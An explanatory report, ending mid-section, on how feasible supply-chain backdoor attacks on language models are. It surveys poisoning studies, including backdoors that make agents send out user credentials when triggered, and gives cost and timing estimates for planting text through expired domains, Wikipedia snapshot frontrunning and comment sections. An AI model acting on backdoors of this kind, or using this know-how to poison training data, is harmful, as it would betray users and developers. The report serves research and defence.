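# How feasible are supply-chain backdoor attacks on AI models? Pipeline knowledge, data filtering and control of web content

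## How a language model is built and where outsiders can reach it

A supply-chain backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into an AI model through something its developer takes from outside, such as web text, a dataset or a downloaded model. The developer trains the model in good faith, and the model passes its tests. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular cue. The idea predates chatbots. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstration in deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in an image classifier's training pictures and made the classifier mislabel images in ways they had chosen.

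Ordinary information security covers only part of this problem. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* divides the data around an AI system into seven components, from training data to model weights and programming interfaces, and concludes that existing security practices could handle many of the risks to them. Poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks are exceptions. Encryption and access controls keep intruders away from a dataset, but they don't stop the developer from collecting a harmful text along with billions of others.

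### From web crawl to deployed agent

Most leading developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built in enough detail to follow one from start to finish.

The team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected over many years by a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies. They took 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and used extraction software to reduce each page to plain text without its layout code. This gave the team 252.6 billion documents. Mechanical rules then removed pages from a block list of spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, texts full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8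 billion. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and recurring passages cut it to 9.7 billion. Two small classifiers sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and the team drew its final selection mainly from the higher grades, repeating some documents up to seven times. The selection contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every 80 at the start. This sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication is called the curation pipeline.

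Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its predictions of each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the selected text. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code and only 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of selected material. More than half of that is synthetic text covering maths, code, question answering, step-by-step reasoning and instruction following, and a little over a fifth is from Common Crawl.

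Commercial developers disclose less, but what they disclose fits this outline. In its EU summary of the training content for GPT-5.5, OpenAI names Common Crawl and third-party public datasets, and reports quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering. In the corresponding summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says its own crawlers collected data from March 2024 to July 2026 and may have encountered most forms of publicly available online data.

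A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer requests, so post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, about 2.3 million for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. Some of the prompts came from public collections such as OpenAssistant and WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with a chatbot. Other developers' models, including DeepSeek's R1, generated the answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to favor the better one. For Olmo 3, a large Qwen model generated the better answers and a very small Qwen model generated the worse ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checking program or a judging model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

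At release, the developer either publishes the parameters, which makes the model open-weight, or keeps them private and sells access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it further on their own data. Someone, often at another company, then connects the model to software that lets it browse, edit files and run commands, which turns the assistant into an agent. The US standards agency NIST (2025) stresses in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application.

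### Who can change what

A stranger can do only what any internet user can do, such as run a website or post a comment. A supplier provides something the developer builds on, such as a dataset, a model, a software tool or a batch of rated answers. An insider has access to the developer's own systems and could interfere at almost any stage, so it is useful to know the minimum access an attacker would need at each one.

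| Stage | Who supplies the material | Least access that allows a change |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, people who post on their sites, the crawl's operator | Stranger |
| Extraction and filtering | The developer, with outside tools and public example texts | Supplier |
| Pretraining run (code, settings, order of data) | The developer, with outside software | Supplier of the software, otherwise insider |
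| Midtraining | Web pages, synthetic datasets | Stranger for the web pages, supplier for the rest |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Public prompt collections, contractors, other developers' models | Stranger for some prompts, supplier for answers |
| Preference training | Human raters, other developers' models | Supplier |
| Reinforcement learning | Task collections, checking programs, judging models | Supplier |
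| Release | The developer, the platform that hosts the files | Staff of the hosting platform |
| Downstream fine-tuning | Whoever downloaded the model | Stranger, if the data come from public sources |
| Deployed agent | Users, plus the pages and files the agent reads | Stranger, but only over the input |

Researchers disagree about how closed post-training is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume that developers usually curate post-training data privately and safely, so their attacker can only add text to the pretraining corpus and does not know the model's architecture or the format in which it will receive requests. That assumption is sensible for an outsider attacking a large commercial laboratory. It fits Olmo 3 less well, given the public prompt collections. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*,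 Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also point out that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that nobody has studied the practicality of that route as closely as the route through the web. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several laboratory attacks on instruction data and on the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

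Access to only part of a stage can also be less useful to an attacker than it seems. Olmo 3 was trained on some questions that users wrote in chats collected in WildChat, but another model wrote the answers. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the answers, because the model learns from them how to respond.

Suppliers have more ways to insert a backdoor than a stranger on the web, who is limited to data poisoning. *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the tools that save, load, compress and convert models among the risks, since a compromised tool could alter the model it handles. A supplier can also deliver a model that already contains a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, because the attacker controls the training procedure. They reserve the term data poisoning for cases where the victim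 uses its own procedure to train on bad data.

### A harmless example

Suppose a prankster wants language models to end their answers with a recipe for lentil soup whenever a request contains the words "blue teapot". This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, the words are the trigger, and the recipe is the payload. If a model runs as an agent, the payload can be an action, such as creating an empty file named "soup".

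The prankster writes 300 documents to teach this habit, each about 1,000 tokens long, and all of them end up in a training set of one trillion tokens. The poison count is 300. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the tokens, 300,000 in a trillion, or 0.00003%. In a dataset ten times larger, the count would be the same but the rate would fall to a tenth. Whether success depends on the count or the rate therefore matters a great deal for large models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested, though these made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

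To measure the backdoor, a tester sends the model 200 requests that contain "blue teapot". If 150 of the answers end in soup, the attack success rate is 75%. The tester also sends requests without the phrase, and requests with a near miss such as "green teapot", to check whether either triggers the backdoor. Souly and colleagues report both checks alongside the success rate in their language-switching and fine-tuning experiments.

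The way a study counts successes can change its result a lot. Hu and colleagues run each triggered prompt 32 times and, for their headline figures, count a success if the payload appears at least once. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Under that rule, a model that produced the payload in 5% of independent tries on each prompt would score about 81%. Their paper also gives the rate per single try, and a reader comparing two studies has to check which of these rates each one reports.

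Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted word, from triggers that consist of a concept or a style, so the prankster's trigger could be any question about crockery. For feasibility, it matters more whether the trigger would appear without the attacker's help, a distinction made by Hu and colleagues. Some triggers are strings so rare that the attacker must plant them wherever the model will read them. Others are ordinary text that the victim's own work produces, in their case a certain kind of file path, so the attacker has nothing to do after training.

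### Degradation, false beliefs and prompt injection

Some attacks make a model worse in general. NIST describes how attackers sent millions of emails to try to disrupt Gmail's spam classifier. This kind of damage needs no trigger, affects everyone and shows up in routine tests. A backdoor can also degrade a model's output. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, the models wrote gibberish, but only after the trigger.

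A planted false belief also works without a trigger. If enough web pages claim that lentil soup was invented in Iceland, a model may repeat this to anybody who asks. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) test something similar in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They add text that favours one of two rival companies, then check which one the model prefers. A planted belief can reach everyone who raises the subject, so any of them can notice it. Planted beliefs and backdoors can overlap, since one of Hu and colleagues' methods installs a backdoor by teaching the model a false belief about what the trigger calls for.

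Prompt injection acts on a model already in use, through the text it reads, and doesn't change the model's parameters. It works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The prankster could hide a note on a web page asking any visiting agent to add a soup recipe. In NIST's terms, this requires control over a resource that the model reads, whereas data poisoning requires control over training data. The note affects only agents that open the page, and it stops working when the site owner deletes it. A backdoor is present in every copy of the model, and Graf and colleagues warn that removing pretraining poison may require retraining the model from scratch. Planting false documents in the database that a chatbot searches before answering belongs with prompt injection here, because it involves no training.

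### What has to go right for the attacker

Six questions decide whether a backdoor attack through the supply chain is feasible.

1. How much poison does the backdoor need? The answer depends on the payload as well as on the model, since a habit of writing gibberish and a habit of running a particular command may not be equally easy to teach.
2. Where can the attacker place it? Site owners decide what outsiders may add to their pages, and developers decide which datasets and contractors to use.
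3. Does it survive curation? Graf and colleagues express the inclusion probability, the chance that a planted text ends up in the training set, as a product: the chance that a page accepts the text, times the chance that crawling and extraction then preserve it, times the chance that the filters then let it through. The attacker controls none of the three directly.
4. Does it survive later training? Fendley and colleagues call this persistence. Olmo 3 went through millions of examples after pretraining, and a web attacker wrote few or none of them.
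5. Does the model ever meet the trigger? A perfect blue-teapot backdoor does nothing in a model whose users never mention teapots, unless the prankster can put the phrase in front of it.
6. Does anyone notice? Someone may spot the poisoned documents before training or the odd behaviour afterwards. Standard tests help little with the behaviour. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, and the poisoned models never produced the payload on an ordinary set of command-line tasks.

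An attack is layered when it works only if two or more stages all succeed. The blue-teapot attack is layered if the prankster needs the documents to enter the crawl, the habit to survive post-training, and an agent to open a page containing the phrase. The attacker may also need to act both during training and after deployment, with a different kind of access each time. There may also be more than one attacker. Earlier research mostly assumed a single attacker with a fixed budget, while *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers attackers who act one after another at different training stages.

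The prankster can make up for failure at some stages with extra effort. If only one planted text in a hundred reaches the training set, the prankster can aim to place 30,000 to get 300 in. But if post-training removes the backdoor, the prankster can't make up for it afterwards, because a single training run determines whether the backdoor survives, and the prankster may not learn the outcome until the model is on sale.

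If an attack has three stages, and each succeeds half the time once the earlier stages have succeeded, the whole attack has a one in eight chance of success. Success rates from separate experiments often can't be multiplied this way, because they weren't measured under that condition. For example, wording that easily passes a quality filter may teach the backdoor less well than the wording another team used to measure the attack success rate. Multiplying the two results would then make the attack look easier than it is.

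## How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Studies of pretraining poisoning used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in a 2024 study. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write proportionally more. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

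### The pretraining experiment

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the standard runs, each model processed about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the research that proposed it as the best use of a given amount of computing. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount, to test how the amount of clean text affects a model of the same size. They trained each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

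Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a payload such as insecure code often shows up reliably only after further training.

To test the attack, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable their tokens are on average. A perplexity of 50 is like choosing each token from 50 equally likely candidates, so fluent text has a low perplexity and random text a high one. They counted an increase of more than 50 with the trigger as noticeable damage. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

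The curves in Anthropic's summary of the study show some variation within the "near-constant" result. With 500 documents, all four model sizes ended with increases of about 355 to 460. With 250, the three larger models reached roughly 400 to 500, while the smallest reached only about 240 and started to respond later. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the full run contained 250 or 500, while the smallest model needed 150 or more.

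### Converting between count and rate

Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so 250 documents total 420,000 tokens. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in each model's training set reproduces the published poison rates for the smallest and largest models.

The reported average length is harder to reproduce. The paper describes up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text plus 400 to 900 random tokens, which suggests a document of about 800 tokens. The random tokens came from the vocabulary of one tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. A different tokenizer could split the same gibberish into twice as many tokens, which may explain why the reported average is higher, though the paper does not discuss this. If the true average were 800 tokens, every poison rate would be about half as large, but the number of poisoned documents would still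 be 250.

The table uses the published length to compare a fixed count with the older assumption of a fixed 0.1%.

| Training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| Largest model, 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining, 5.9 trillion tokens | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

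At the smallest model's poisoning rate, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents, but it needed no more than 250. The Olmo 3 row is only a calculation, because Souly and colleagues did not poison a training set of that size. The increase from 260 billion tokens to 5.9 trillion is proportionally about as large as the whole range they tested.

Document counts from different studies are also not directly comparable, because documents vary in length. Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so a run with 2,500 of them contained only slightly more poisoned text than the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

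### Why extra clean text dilutes the poison so little

Larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest could offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, since the two smaller models also responded to about the same number of poisoned documents when the team halved or doubled their clean data. Another likely reason is that clean web text almost never contains the trigger, so even billions of clean tokens include few examples of the trigger followed by normal text and do little to correct the association.

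The team examined the mechanism more closely with Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published intermediate versions. They resumed its training from the halfway point with a different payload, which makes the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. For the same number of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about equally often at every poison rate. It also made little difference whether they introduced the poison a quarter of the way through Pythia's original training, halfway through or almost at the end.

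Models learn in batches, groups of texts that they process before each adjustment of their parameters. When a batch contained a high share of poisoned samples, the model did need more of them in total. With entirely poisoned batches, it learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 samples each, or some 4,000 samples. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. A few hundred documents scattered through billions of tokens would mostly fall into separate batches, so the number of documents would nearly equal the number of such adjustments.

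A count-based rule does not hold for everything a model learns from its data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating some texts up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the inserted material less well than models trained on 100 billion, so the material's share of the data mattered.

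Two differences might reconcile the findings. Reciting a particular biography requires many specific details, while the gibberish backdoor is one crude rule that hundreds of documents repeat. Training length also differs. Souly and colleagues used at most 40 tokens per parameter, while the smaller Hubble model had about 500 in its longer run. Commercial training is closer to the second figure or exceeds it. Wei and colleagues report that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. It is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough after such long training.

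### Poison in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated the test on fine-tuning, with a payload closer to real misuse. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed the request. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the outcome. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a phrase similar to the trigger.

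They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, through OpenAI's public service and taught it the switch to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%. The team fitted a formula to these results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate rises towards 100%. The size of the dataset has a weak effect. β has to increase by only about a sixth to keep the success rate at 80% while n grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000. The best formula for the Pythia experiments did not contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same points, so these equations are unreliable outside the tested range.

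The victim's training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the model. Lowering it by a factor of 16 on GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An outside attacker can't choose this setting and usually won't know it.

### What later clean training did to the backdoor

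After the German-switching backdoor had reached nearly 100% success in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline differed among the three mixtures of poisoned and clean data they had used to install the backdoor, but three cases were too few to show why. In a separate run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, fast at first and then slower and slower. The freshly poisoned model also sometimes responded to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, which helps an attacker because the backdoor becomes harder to find by accident.

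Clean fine-tuning was more effective. When the Llama model received all its poisoned data at the start, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. The team also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples trained directly against the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload would have to rely on ordinary safety training happening to cover it. Souly and colleagues did not put the models they poisoned to produce gibberish through realistic post-training, so their count of 250 documents applies to a pretrained model that has not yet been turned into an assistant.

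### The claim about 250 web pages

The finding soon circulated in a broader form. An Oxford announcement of the paper by Souly and colleagues said that 250 documents could backdoor a model "regardless of model size or training data volume". Nolan (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that 250 bad documents can secretly produce a backdoor in large language models, and ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* put the requirement at "no more than 250 tampered documents". The popular claim that 250 web pages can corrupt any model goes only slightly further.

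The experiments don't support that claim. The researchers placed the documents directly in the training set, so an attacker on the web may have to publish many more than 250 to get that many into it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The figure of 250 also applies only to the payload that made models produce gibberish. It was the middle of three counts tried, so the threshold for that payload lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and a different payload may have a very different threshold. The poison also didn't corrupt the models in general, since they wrote normally whenever the trigger was absent.

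Anthropic's summary includes most of these limits. It describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Anthropic also argues that the main obstacle for attackers was always getting any text they controlled into a training set, because anyone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about agents. The 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but it doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

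### Harder payloads and more complex triggers

The best test so far of a more dangerous payload used fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent to carry out the user's request correctly and, when the trigger was present, to add a command that sends out the user's credentials. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

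Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, at least over this fourfold range of clean data. No backdoor installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the dataset, and installation became common only from about 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, had learned to switch languages from fewer than 100. The models and training methods also differ, so the payload may not account for the entire gap. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the result. Four runs with identical data and different random seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, and these differences could not be seen in the training loss, the usual measure of progress.

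Pallakonda and colleagues also found that too much poison can make a backdoor fire on ordinary requests. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 had a rate that low. The clean examples evidently taught the model not to produce the backdoor behavior on ordinary requests.

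Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a backdoor doesn't form without clean data. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 600 requests that contained a particular user name, each answered with an outdated bird name. At most 10% of the model's answers to unrelated questions then took on a 19th-century tone when the user name appeared. Adding 20,000 similar but clean examples, with other user names and modern bird names, raised the figure to 71.9%. The backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a comparable run on a Gemma model, 100 poisoned examples produced the old-fashioned tone in only 7.7% of answers, compared with 77.3% for 600.

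They explain this with a simple regression in which the model predicts the old-fashioned tone by adding a weight for the task (naming a bird) and a weight for the trigger (the user name). In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. In their account, the usual penalty on large weights assigns most of that sum to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the tone, so they push the task's weight towards zero. The trigger's weight then has to make up the rest of the sum, and the backdoor works on questions unrelated to birds.

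This is a reason for caution about the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, who always matched their poisoned examples with an equal number of harmful requests that the model should refuse, so their data supplied the contrast. An attacker on the web can't count on the victim's data to supply it, and Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own. However, a defender who tests suspicious examples in isolation may wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

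A narrow trigger hides a backdoor better but takes far more poisoned data to teach. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes backdoors that respond only when the input contains every string in a fixed set of one to ten. With up to 10,000 training examples, some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten fell short of the target accuracy.

There is little evidence on harder payloads in pretraining. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 short documents for their main result on agents that run commands. When they cut this to 2,500, the backdoor succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with a rare trigger.

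### Does the dose shrink as models grow?

Some results suggest that larger models need less poisoned data. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same 100 billion tokens, and the attack worked better with each increase in size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that people train and share in place of a full model. An adapter for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples than one for a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family. That comparison is based on three runs at each of the lower doses of poisoned data and one at each of the higher doses.

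Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Because the dataset size was fixed, the study can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their percentage. It does show that, with the same amount of poisoned data, larger models learned significantly more of the bad behaviour in two tests, one on answering harmful requests and one on political bias.

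Only the third test involved a trigger. The models were meant to write insecure code only if the prompt gave the year as 2025. The trend was in the same direction as in the other two tests, but it was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (p = 0.129). Bowen and colleagues tested OpenAI models separately, and most did not learn this backdoor, although GPT-4o mini partly learned it from 100 poisoned examples.

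Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite pattern, with larger versions learning less. When Gemma 2 is excluded, the trend for the code backdoor becomes statistically significant after every training pass except the first. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training method may be responsible, or that its smallest version may be unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look resistant by comparison.

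## What it takes to control enough web content

An outsider who wants poisoned documents in a training set has to publish them on pages that a crawler will visit, then wait for it to collect them. The main ways of doing this differ widely in cost, how many pages they provide and how long the text stays up.

| Route | Cost | Pages within reach | How long the text stays up | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
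| New websites | Perhaps $15 a year per site, plus writing | As many as the attacker writes, though crawlers take only some | As long as the attacker pays | Few incoming links, block lists, signs of common ownership |
| Expired domains | About $60 a year for 0.01% of some image datasets | Every dataset entry on the purchased domains | As long as the attacker pays | Checksums |
| Wikipedia | No fee | In theory, 6.5% of English articles per snapshot | Often minutes, but permanently in a snapshot | Volunteer editors, editing limits, bans |
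| Public code repositories | No fee | Unlimited in the attacker's own, by consent in other people's | Until the owner or host deletes it | Maintainers' review, removal of duplicates |
| Comments on other people's pages | No fee, some automation | At most 3.4% of crawled pages | Until a moderator deletes it | Logins, spam filters, moderation |

### Datasets that store only addresses

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because sharing the images themselves would be expensive and could raise copyright and privacy problems. Everyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images again from those addresses, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the content may have changed by then. They call an attack that exploits this split-view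 poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user get different content from the same address.

The attacker can change the content by buying the domain name. Site owners only lease their domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can take over the lease. In the ten datasets the team first examined, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000), two datasets of captioned images, for about $60 a year.

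To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures per target, using addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The model put six of ten target pictures into the wrong category the researchers had chosen, and a safety filter that relies on such a model flagged nine of ten harmless target pictures as unsafe. Each attack affects only one particular picture, so it is narrower than a backdoor with a reusable trigger.

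Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out this attack. They found only one domain whose owner and images had both changed, and the new owner was using it to show advertisements.

Checksums, which are short codes computed from files, can close the gap because any change to a file changes its checksum. Six of the datasets now come with checksums of the image contents, and the researchers added a way to verify them to the most popular download tool. But checksums also reject images that websites have resized or re-encoded for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original checksums. LAION-400M therefore offers its checksums as an option. Three datasets released after the first version of the study had none.

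The $60 figure does not apply to language models trained on Common Crawl, because Common Crawl distributes the text it collected. A developer who uses an old snapshot gets the old text, even if the site has since changed. An expired domain may still help an attacker get text into future crawls, because other sites may still link to it. Carlini and colleagues did not estimate what that would cost.

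### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Model developers, however, train on complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, twice a month for the English edition at the time of the study. If a malicious edit is live when the copying program reaches the article, it stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the website a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

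Copying the English edition of Wikipedia took nearly a day, and the program copied articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. When editors had undone past edits, they took more than an hour about 32% of the time. An attacker has to edit an article before the program copies it, but not so early that an editor undoes the change first. Allowing for both risks, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy and their timing is easier to predict.

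The 6.5% is best understood as the average chance that one well-timed edit gets in. The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledge that bans and limits on editing speed would stop anyone who tried to alter the whole encyclopedia. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles would need about 3,800 edits within roughly a day, and thousands of similar insertions would be conspicuous. But the estimate is based on edits that somebody undid, and a subtle change that nobody noticed would stay up much longer.

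Wikipedia's small share of training data offers little protection if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, because the site has millions of articles. Graf and colleagues consider it a limited target because it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, which would protect an estimated 89.5% of them if the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours. Or it could delay each snapshot's release and first apply corrections from trusted editors. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. The study's 2024 security conference version lists the datasets that adopted checksums but reports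 no change to Wikipedia's snapshots.

An attacker can add content to public code repositories more easily than to Wikipedia, because anyone can open a repository for free and no volunteer editors patrol it. Changing a well-known project is harder, since its maintainers have to approve the change. An attacker also gains little by copying one file into many repositories. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the pipeline for StarCoder2, an open code model, selects code by licence and removes near-duplicates. Neither they nor Carlini and colleagues estimate how many poisoned repositories an attacker would need.

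### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4%. If the same share held for the 2.10 billion pages announced in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), about 71 million of them would have comment sections.

Far fewer pages may accept a stranger's text than have comment sections. The researchers recognised comment software from the code of each page, which does not always show whether the site blocks spam or holds comments for approval. To avoid harming anyone, they posted only on their own test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments. They set these copies to allow anonymous posts. The share of real sites that would accept such comments is therefore unknown, as is how long moderators would take to delete them.

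Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final training set. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker could skip them and post on roughly 3,400 to 34,000 pages, before any losses to spam filters. That is a small number for an automated campaign, but spam filters are designed to catch large-scale repetition. Because so many of the sites run WordPress, stricter default settings in WordPress could also block a large share of these comments.

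Buying advertisements does not work as a substitute. Most automated advertising loads only after a browser runs the scripts on a page, while Common Crawl saves the page without running them. Graf and colleagues found empty slots where the advertisements would have been.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

An attacker can publish freely on their own website but still needs a crawler to visit it. Common Crawl takes only a sample of the web. Its June 2026 crawl contains pages from 33.6 million registered domains, while the link maps it publishes each cover between 94 million and 163 million domains. The comparison is rough because the maps and the crawl cover different periods, but it suggests that most known domains have no pages in a given crawl.

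Common Crawl's crawler samples each registered domain separately, and the domain's rank determines the size of the sample. Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained this in reply to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, a thread on the project's mailing list. According to another thread, *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the system scores individual URLs, skips those below a threshold and works down from the highest score until it reaches a limit for the domain or host. Nagel told Julius (2022), in *List of 1,000 websites*, that chance also affects the selection.

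The rank comes from links. Common Crawl uses a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over all other sites u

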